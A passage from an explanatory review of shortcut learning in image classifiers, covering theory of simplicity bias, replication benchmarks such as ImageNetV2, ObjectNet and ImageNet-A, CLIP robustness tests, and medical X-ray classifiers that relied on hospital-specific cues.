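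They also proved that linear networks have no such bias. This is compatible with the worked example, where a linear classifier overweighted a large shortcut, because they measured something different. They tested whether rescaling a cue changes the direction of the network's prediction function, apart from its overall size, and in their linear model it never does. That function still gives larger cues more weight, just as the first gradient step does. The categories in their experiments also overlapped, so a linear classifier had a definite best rule that it could reach, whereas in the worked example the weights can keep growing forever and the effect of the shortcut's size lasts much longer.

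Hermann and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird type matched the label 99% of the time. The networks relied on the background more than the statistically best classifier would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background. This is good evidence that availability matters in realistic images as well as in artificial data.

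Measuring the availability of an unknown shortcut is harder. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposed a measure, but its values rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label, so it did not fully separate availability from predictivity. The measure also failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

### Equal scores, different models

All these theories describe a preference that similar networks should share. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that chance also matters. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on an i.i.d. test but behave differently on other kinds of data.

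One study trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet identically except for the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other random choices in training. It then tested the networks on ordinary photographs and on photographs with severe artificial damage.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
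| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

The networks scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images. A network's score on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of its score on damaged ones. Larger networks first trained on many more photographs were more accurate on every test, but their scores still varied much more on damaged images than on ordinary ones.

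D'Amour and colleagues argue that identically trained networks would fail in the same way if a conflict between the training data and real use were the whole explanation. But most of the failure in the table is shared, since pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points while the standard deviation between networks was 2.4. Underspecification explains why a developer can't know which of the 50 networks will cope best, but it doesn't explain the large drop common to all of them. That drop may come from a shared preference for certain cues or a lack of pixelated training images.

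### When the intended cue catches up

Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored complex cues completely, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks trained on Waterbirds had learned features of the birds and needed only a new last layer to use those features. More recent work suggests that both can happen, depending on how many exceptions to the shortcut the data contain and how difficult the intended cue is to learn.

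In controlled experiments, *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that stronger or simpler shortcuts slowed the learning of the intended cue. Separate groups of neurons learned the two cues, and the network kept the shortcut even after it had fully learned the intended cue. This explains why replacing the last layer can reduce reliance on the shortcut, since a new layer can give less weight to the neurons that carry it.

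In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved part of this account for a two-layer ReLU network trained by ordinary gradient descent on small batches, without treating the network as linear. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are the same or different (the XOR function), so neither alone helps predict it. The third number is a shortcut that agrees with the label except in a fraction *λ* of cases.

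In this analysis, the shortcut's weights grow exponentially at first, while the weights for the XOR rule start far behind. The network soon classifies most examples confidently, which shrinks the gradient it needs to learn the XOR rule. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, even when there is enough data to learn the XOR rule if the shortcut were absent. The network learns the shortcut first because it is linear (simplicity bias), and this then suppresses learning of the harder rule (gradient starvation).

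The proof applies only when the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as *d* grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar rely on simulations and a simplified analysis of a single neuron. With 100 inputs and 10% exceptions, the shortcut still suppressed the XOR rule. With more exceptions, some neurons began to learn the rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports a similar sequence on a version of Coloured MNIST, where the network learned colour quickly and the digits became dominant only later. Randomness in the training data could preserve the shortcut's dominance.

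*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a network should switch from a shortcut to the true rule. It treats learning as compression, in which training favors the rule with the smallest total of bits needed to describe the rule and bits needed to describe the labels given that rule. With a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, describing the labels takes about 0.29 bits per image. If the true rule is perfect but takes 1,000 more bits to describe, its total becomes smaller after about 3,500 images. If the shortcut is always right, the shortcut's total stays smaller however many images there are. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on partly artificial data moved from simple to complex cues in the predicted order. Shah and colleagues' 7-slab experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory, because networks kept relying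 on a cue that was right 95% of the time although they had enough data to learn the perfect ones.

Other recent studies show that the preference depends on developers' choices. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces simplicity bias to a network's architecture, particularly its activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer training algorithm that learns different features at more even rates. The researchers added a misleading pixel to images of digits. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but ordinary gradient descent did better when it was faint, because the digit was then the dominant cue and simplicity bias favoured it. A weaker simplicity bias is therefore not always an advantage.

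Most of the proofs concern linear models, networks with one hidden layer, or networks so wide that they behave almost linearly. They also assume one shortcut and one intended cue, which the researcher has already separated. Deep networks may behave differently. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on data with and without a shortcut, layer by layer, and found that shortcut learning was spread throughout the network. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deep layers by losing information about the intended cue. Where that loss is severe, retraining only the last layer would recover little of the intended cue.

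## New photographs of the same kinds of object

Experiments with pasted backgrounds and planted cues don't show how much shortcuts matter in unedited photographs, so several groups collected new photographs for the tasks of existing benchmarks. These images have no cut edges or added cues, but they usually differ from the old ones in several ways at once, which makes a drop in accuracy harder to explain.

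### Collecting ImageNet again

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded at about the same time as those in ImageNet. Paid online workers then looked at grids of 48 candidates for a category and picked the ones that showed it. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The researchers mixed original ImageNet photographs into the grids to measure their selection frequencies too. They then chose ten new photographs per category, matching the spread of selection frequencies in the originals as closely as they could, and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

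| Model | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet (best network on the original test) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors (no deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. Drops this large can't be due to chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is at most one percentage point.

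Another possible cause was overfitting to the test itself. Researchers had compared models on the same test images for years and might have kept whichever designs happened to suit those images. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most on new photographs. The opposite happened. Across all the models, accuracy on the new test was approximately

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points,

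so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. On a similar repeat of CIFAR-10, each point was worth about 1.7. Recht and colleagues note that overfitting could still have cost all the models the same amount, which this comparison would not reveal.

They concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and tested this by drawing two more sets from the same pool of candidates.

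| How the researchers chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To match the original ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every photograph | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets used correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. The best and worst convolutional networks the researchers tested differed by the same amount, excluding AlexNet and networks of similar accuracy. A benchmark score therefore depends heavily on how strictly the organisers filtered the photographs.

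### A flaw in the matching

The first row of that table is puzzling, since the original photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71 and the new ones should have been no harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to noise in the workers' votes. They illustrate the problem with a pile of fair coins and a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time, along with the rigged ones. The two groups now have identical records, but the fair coins will land heads less often on the next ten flips.

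The pool of Flickr candidates contained many unclear photographs, and some of them got more votes than they deserved by chance. The original ImageNet photographs came from a stricter selection, so a high vote for one of them was less likely to be due to chance. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph again, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, the drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

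Most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 comes from photographs that people also find less clear. The drop is weak evidence that the networks relied on shortcuts, because a network that followed the intended rule might also do worse on unclear photographs.

### Household objects in unusual positions

People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a dining room, and the images in both versions of ImageNet reflect such habits. To avoid such patterns, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid people to take photographs in their own homes. A phone app told each worker which object to find, which of four rooms to put it in, which of 50 ways to turn it, and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. The app chose the room, rotation and viewpoint at random so that they would not help predict the object. The researchers checked the 95,824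 photographs they received and kept 50,000. These show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

On those 113 categories, six networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own photographs. ResNet-152 got 29% right. Seven people got about 95% when the researchers asked them which objects were in each scene, which is easier than choosing a single label.

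Barbu and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the three controls. For ResNet-152, accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. But they ranked the rooms separately for each category before averaging, which exaggerates the differences. Each category has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. If the room made no difference and the network got 29% right everywhere, chance alone would put the best room about 15 points above the worst. The figures for rotation and viewpoint have the same problem, so this breakdown can't show how much each control matters.

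Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the new photographs. Eight photographs per category raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 raised it to 50%. On eleven other collections of images, eight images per category typically add about 37 points. A new last layer might have corrected for unfamiliarity with photographs taken by phone, so the networks' trouble with ObjectNet has other causes too.

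Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, raised a simpler objection. Many of the photographs show several objects but have only one label, and a network that names one of the other objects gets no credit. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points, and for bananas it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. He estimated that a gap of at least 15 points from ImageNet would remain even if the original results improved by 30. He also found some photographs with wrong labels, including one labelled as a pillow and one as a skirt, and others that people could hardly recognise. He did not count the wrong labels, but the gap is too large for a few of them to explain.

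### Photographs selected because a network failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked for unedited photographs that would fool classifiers. To make their test set, ImageNet-A, they chose 200 ImageNet categories that are hard to confuse with each other and proceeded as follows:

1. They downloaded photographs of each category from Flickr, the nature website iNaturalist and a search engine.
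2. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of every photograph. They deleted the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct category a probability above 15%.
3. They limited how often the same mistake could appear, so that one common confusion would not dominate the test.
4. They picked clear photographs of a single category by hand.

For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and they kept 80 of those. The whole set has 7,500 photographs.

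Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal photographs of these categories. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, as expected after such a filter, but networks with other designs also did poorly. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and the best vision transformer in the comparison scored 28.2%. The researchers estimated their own accuracy at about 90%. These networks date from 2021 or earlier, so the scores reflect the weaknesses of that generation.

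The mistakes suggest some of the cues that networks use. Networks tended to label a photograph as a hummingbird when it showed only a hummingbird feeder, and they associated snow with shovels and wood with nails. For a series of video frames of a swimming alligator, their answers included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Hendrycks and colleagues inferred these cues by looking through tens of thousands of photographs, but did not remove the cues to check that they caused the mistakes.

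Two remedies from earlier experiments did not help. Training on painted photographs to reduce reliance on texture raised accuracy by only 0.13 points, and adversarial training lowered it to 1.68%. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled photographs raised accuracy to 11.41%.

Like failures under attack, failures on ImageNet-A are weak evidence about ordinary use, since only one in a thousand of the dragonfly photographs was included in the test. But nobody altered these photographs, and networks that weren't used to select them also misclassified them, so the failures are not limited to one network.

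### Cows on beaches and cameras in new places

Perhaps the most familiar example of a shortcut is the cow on a beach, from Beery, Van Horn and Perona's *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). They gave three photographs to Clarifai, a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third photograph, also by the sea, the top five included "mammal" but not "cow". These photographs illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

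The main experiment in the same paper used camera traps, automatic cameras that biologists leave in the wild to take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays still, so its background hardly changes, and each place has its own mix of species. The scenery can therefore help a classifier guess the animal. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained an Inception network on images from ten places, then tested it on images taken at those places on other days and on images from nine new places. The overall mix of species was similar in both tests.

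| Images | Error at known places | Error at new places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping removed most of the background, and the gap between known and new places narrowed from 22 points to 11. This is consistent with the network having relied on the scenery. But cropping also makes the animal larger, which helps recognition anyway. Even with cropping, the error rate was more than twice as high at new places as at known ones. The cameras also differ in angle, lighting and type of flash, and some of those differences remain visible in a cropped image.

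Most developers had not measured this gap. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) notes that most earlier systems for labelling such images were trained and tested at the same places. Someone who installed one at a new site could therefore have expected far fewer mistakes than it would make. Researchers still use the images to study this problem. *WildIng* (2026), for instance, uses them, along with images from the African savanna, to test a model for recognising wildlife in different regions.

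### Accuracy on the line

The drops show that a benchmark score overstates how well a classifier will do on new photographs, but the score may still be useful for choosing between classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 trained models on pairs of tests, one i.i.d. and one o.o.d. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points for many pairs lay almost exactly on a straight line.

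*R*² measures the fit and is 1 when all the points are on the line. It was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, 0.997 for CIFAR-10 and a repeat of it, and 0.984 for satellite images from different regions and years. Deep networks followed the same line as much older methods, such as labelling an image according to its nearest neighbours in the training set. Training for longer, or on more images from the same source, moved a model along the line but not off it.

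The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which converts each accuracy *a* to Φ⁻¹(*a*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model that would produce this pattern. Suppose each photograph has a difficulty *τ*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and each classifier has a skill *s*. If the classifier is right with probability Φ(*s* − *τ*), its accuracy on the whole test is

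Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1)).

Φ⁻¹ of the accuracy is then a linear function of skill on any test, so the results on two tests must lie on a line. If the new test has a higher average difficulty but the same variance, every classifier drops by the same amount on this scale. On ImageNetV2, three classifiers had similar drops of 0.31 to 0.36. PNASNet went from 0.95 to 0.59, AlexNet from 0.16 to −0.15, and the Fisher-vector classifier from −0.38 to −0.70.

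These results are evidence against the strong claim that benchmark accuracy is misleading. If networks had improved on ImageNet mainly by learning quirks of its photographs, newer networks would not have continued to outperform older ones on new photographs. The linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on new photographs held even for ObjectNet, where Barbu and colleagues had tried to remove such quirks.

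However, the classifiers could all share a shortcut and still fall on a straight line. Photographs without the shortcut would then be hard for all of them, but the better classifiers would still score higher. The line also reveals little about the level of accuracy, since the networks tested on ObjectNet kept their order while losing 40 points or more. It describes models across a wide range of accuracies, and is much less useful for choosing between models with nearly equal scores, such as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks, which differed far more on pixelated images than on ordinary ones.

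### Where the line breaks

The pattern fails on some tests. On tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images, models with an i.i.d. accuracy of 95% scored between about 50%, the level expected from guessing, and 95%. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, *R*² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, with neighbouring pixels varying together.

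They offer a theory of when to expect a line. Suppose the images in two categories form two clouds of points, and a new test multiplies the distance between the clouds by *α*, multiplies their spread by *γ*, and also moves them in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (*α*/*γ*) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy),

with an error that shrinks as 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of values in each image. The random movement hardly matters because, with so many dimensions, it is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the direction the classifier uses. The result no longer holds if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction.

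Adversarial examples, ImageNet-A and, in effect, any test that reverses a known shortcut are tests of that kind. On Waterbirds, for example, the ordinary network had a better average score than the network trained with Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, but did worse on birds in unusual places. Strong correlations between the two scores on other tests do not rule out a case like this.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions in which models with higher i.i.d. accuracy tend to do worse on new data. This can happen when the training labels contain errors and the images have many irrelevant features that a model can use to memorise those errors. A shortcut can have the same effect by making a model rely less on the intended cue.

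### Effective robustness and CLIP

Since a better score usually brings better results on new photographs, a model's o.o.d. accuracy partly reflects its general quality. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called effective robustness, which is how far a model lies above the line. If *β* is the line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models, a model *f* has an effective robustness of

*ρ*(*f*) = new accuracy of *f* − *β*(original accuracy of *f*).

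For a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, Recht and colleagues' formula predicts 1.11 × 75 − 20.2 = 63% on ImageNetV2. If the model scores 69%, its effective robustness is the difference, about 6 points. For years, hardly any change in training methods moved models off the line given by this formula.

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021. Because it learned from captions, it classifies a photograph by comparing it with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a vulture", and picking the best match. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, report that it lost only about 6 points on ImageNetV2, where most ImageNet models lose 12. It also stood well above the line on ObjectNet, sketches and artworks.

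Captions might have been the cause, but CLIP also differed from earlier classifiers in several other ways. To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. Both networks stayed close to the line for ImageNet models, so learning from captions made no noticeable difference when the images were the same.

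They then did the reverse, training a network on 15 million varied web images without teaching it any language. The network learned first from the images alone, then from labels the researchers made by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet categories. It was about as accurate and robust as a CLIP model trained on the same images. The number of images can't explain the robustness either, because more images from the same source only move a model along the line. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images without paying people to label them.

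The networks in the caption experiment were weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so applying the conclusion to the full CLIP requires some extrapolation. But the conclusion fits another result. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models and found that CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly after the researchers fitted a new last layer to ImageNet's labels. The images used to train the last layer apparently matter even when the rest of the network stays fixed.

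The same finding makes CLIP's scores harder to interpret. Sketches are out of distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, but probably not for one trained on 400 million web images. Some of the test images may also have been in CLIP's training data. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found that CLIP's training data contained older out-of-distribution benchmarks. This doesn't establish how much of CLIP's advantage comes from having seen the test images, and a model can also benefit from having seen similar ones.

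Barbu and colleagues had anticipated that copies of ObjectNet images could end up in later training collections. To make copies recognisable, they put a red border one pixel wide around every image, for testers to remove. They also pointed out that a popular collection of bird photographs had already turned out to overlap with ImageNet.

### A background test made for CLIP

Wang and colleagues argued that CLIP looked robust partly because researchers had designed the tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, so they built a test, CounterAnimal, around CLIP's own weaknesses. They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, discarded unclear ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the background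 where the model did best went into the easy group (7,174 images), and those with the background where it did worst went into the hard group (5,926).

The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but only 70.91% of those on grass, and 87.76% of vultures against the sky but only 41.84% of those in trees. The photographs were chosen using this model, which made large differences inevitable, so the results for other CLIP models are better evidence.

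| CLIP model (from smaller to larger) | Training images | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION, 400 million | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion, more carefully filtered | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
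| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 |

All 21 CLIP models that Wang and colleagues list did worse on the hard group. Larger models and better-filtered training data reduced the drop, while more data of the same quality made little difference. Models trained on ImageNet had smaller drops than CLIP models. This doesn't show that they are more robust in general, because the researchers selected these photographs based on CLIP's failures, as Hendrycks and colleagues had selected theirs based on ResNet-50's.

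Wang and colleagues use the drop to measure how much models rely on the background, but the two groups of photographs also differ in other ways. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree is usually perched and may be partly hidden by branches. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) includes a more direct check, with results for a CLIP model on whole photographs and on the animals cut out of them.

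| What the model saw | Common background | Rare background | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole photograph | 83.51% | 68.04% | 15.47 |
| Animal only | 81.59% | 68.36% | 13.23 |
| Background only | 70.16% | 52.96% | 17.20 |

Removing the background shrank the gap by only about 2 points, so most of the gap seems to come from differences in the animals themselves, such as their pose or how clearly they are visible. The last row shows that the model can get a lot from the background alone, although 52.96% on rare backgrounds is suspiciously high. The cut-outs may have left the animal's outline or part of its body in the picture.

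*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause of the drops that Wang and colleagues reported. *SwordBench* (2026) still uses CounterAnimal and describes the drop as a sign that CLIP relies partly on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tries to isolate that reliance by placing objects from 33 categories on the same set of generated backgrounds. This keeps the object constant but reintroduces the artificial images that new photographs were meant to avoid.

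CLIP also has weaknesses that these tests were not designed to find. *From What to How* (2025) identified more than 220 cases in which parts of CLIP models responded to the wrong thing. CLIP was less affected by spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with text in the image.

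## Medical image classifiers tested at other hospitals

Researchers can test a medical image classifier on images from a hospital that supplied none of its training images. The organs and diseases are the same, but the machines, staff and patients differ. Several studies found that classifiers did worse at new hospitals, and some traced part of the decline to shortcuts such as text markers or the look of one hospital's X-rays.

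Most of these studies report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table shows the networks'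 AUCs on images from patients who were not in their training data.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The third network, trained on both hospitals' images, reached 0.931 on the combined test, but within each hospital it told sick patients from healthy ones only about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. The extra accuracy came from comparing patients across hospitals, where the hospital was a strong clue because pneumonia rates differed so much. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

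In Indiana, the third network's AUC was 0.815, significantly lower than 0.931. The main problem was that 0.931 overstated how well the network could recognise pneumonia, not that it was bad at reading Indiana's X-rays. It scored higher there than the other two networks did, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margin of error is about 0.07.

### A rule that knows only the hospital

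A rule that ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient would do surprisingly well. These are the numbers of images:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |

Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the images with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 79.9% of those without. If someone picks one image of each kind at random, the rule ranks them correctly when the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which has a probability of 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731. Both come from the same hospital with a probability of 0.252, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore

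0.731 + ½ × 0.252 = 0.857.

This rule scored 0.861 on Zech and colleagues' test images, higher than any of their networks scored within a single hospital.

To use this rule, a network has to recognise the hospital from the X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do so, and it identified the hospital in 99.95% of NIH's test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

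Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia networks were recognising the hospital, since being able to do so doesn't prove that they did. They made five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The hospital-only column below follows from each hospital's pneumonia rate.

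| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only rule | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the networks did better at the two training hospitals but no better in Indiana. When pneumonia rates at the training hospitals were equal, the networks did about as well there as in Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop in performance, because only the correlation between hospital and pneumonia changed. The Indiana figures have a margin of error of about 0.09, so the differences between them are less certain.

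Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand. An experiment like Waterbirds can't uncover a cue like this, because its designers have to choose the cue in advance. Hospital data also show how strong such correlations are when nobody has deliberately introduced them.

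### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this arrangement in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took 408 COVID-19 X-rays from an online collection, which included many images cropped from scientific papers, and used the NIH images as negatives. Any difference between the two sources then predicted the label perfectly. Remedies such as group DRO need at least a few exceptions to a shortcut, and this dataset had none.

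The networks did well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, which all came from one region. These networks also did well on images from their own source and badly on images from the original sources, so collecting images from one region had not solved the problem.

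DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler networks, which might have learned fewer shortcuts, had as large a drop. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some X-rays labelled "COVID-19" might have shown no visible sign of the disease. The gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of it.

They then used heatmaps to look for the cues. The heatmaps often marked the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Because heatmaps can mislead, the researchers also tested the cues by editing X-rays. In one pair of images, they swapped the markers of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the second patient by about a million and divided the first patient's by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size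 usually had a much smaller effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

These edits show that the networks used markers and positioning, though the figures come from a few example images. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This goes further than the measured loss of half, because they argued that some of the remaining performance could also come from shortcuts that networks can recognise at new hospitals, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam.

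The networks probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his computer science department at the University of Washington, that clinical use was likely to be "rare or nonexistent". Better data collection seems to reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test a dataset for particular shortcuts. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, a popular collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

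### What else can lower the score

Harder images or different labelling can lower a classifier's score at a new hospital even if it follows the intended rule. The hospitals in Zech and colleagues' study differed in both their patients and their labels. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's showed outpatients. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues point out that such differences can also raise a score, for example if doctors have chosen only clear cases for the new test.

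A classifier's score can also fall within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from one institution, collected over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which also supplied its training images, and 0.67 on the second.

### Chest drains

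Some shortcuts still work at other hospitals because doctors everywhere follow the same practice. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray.

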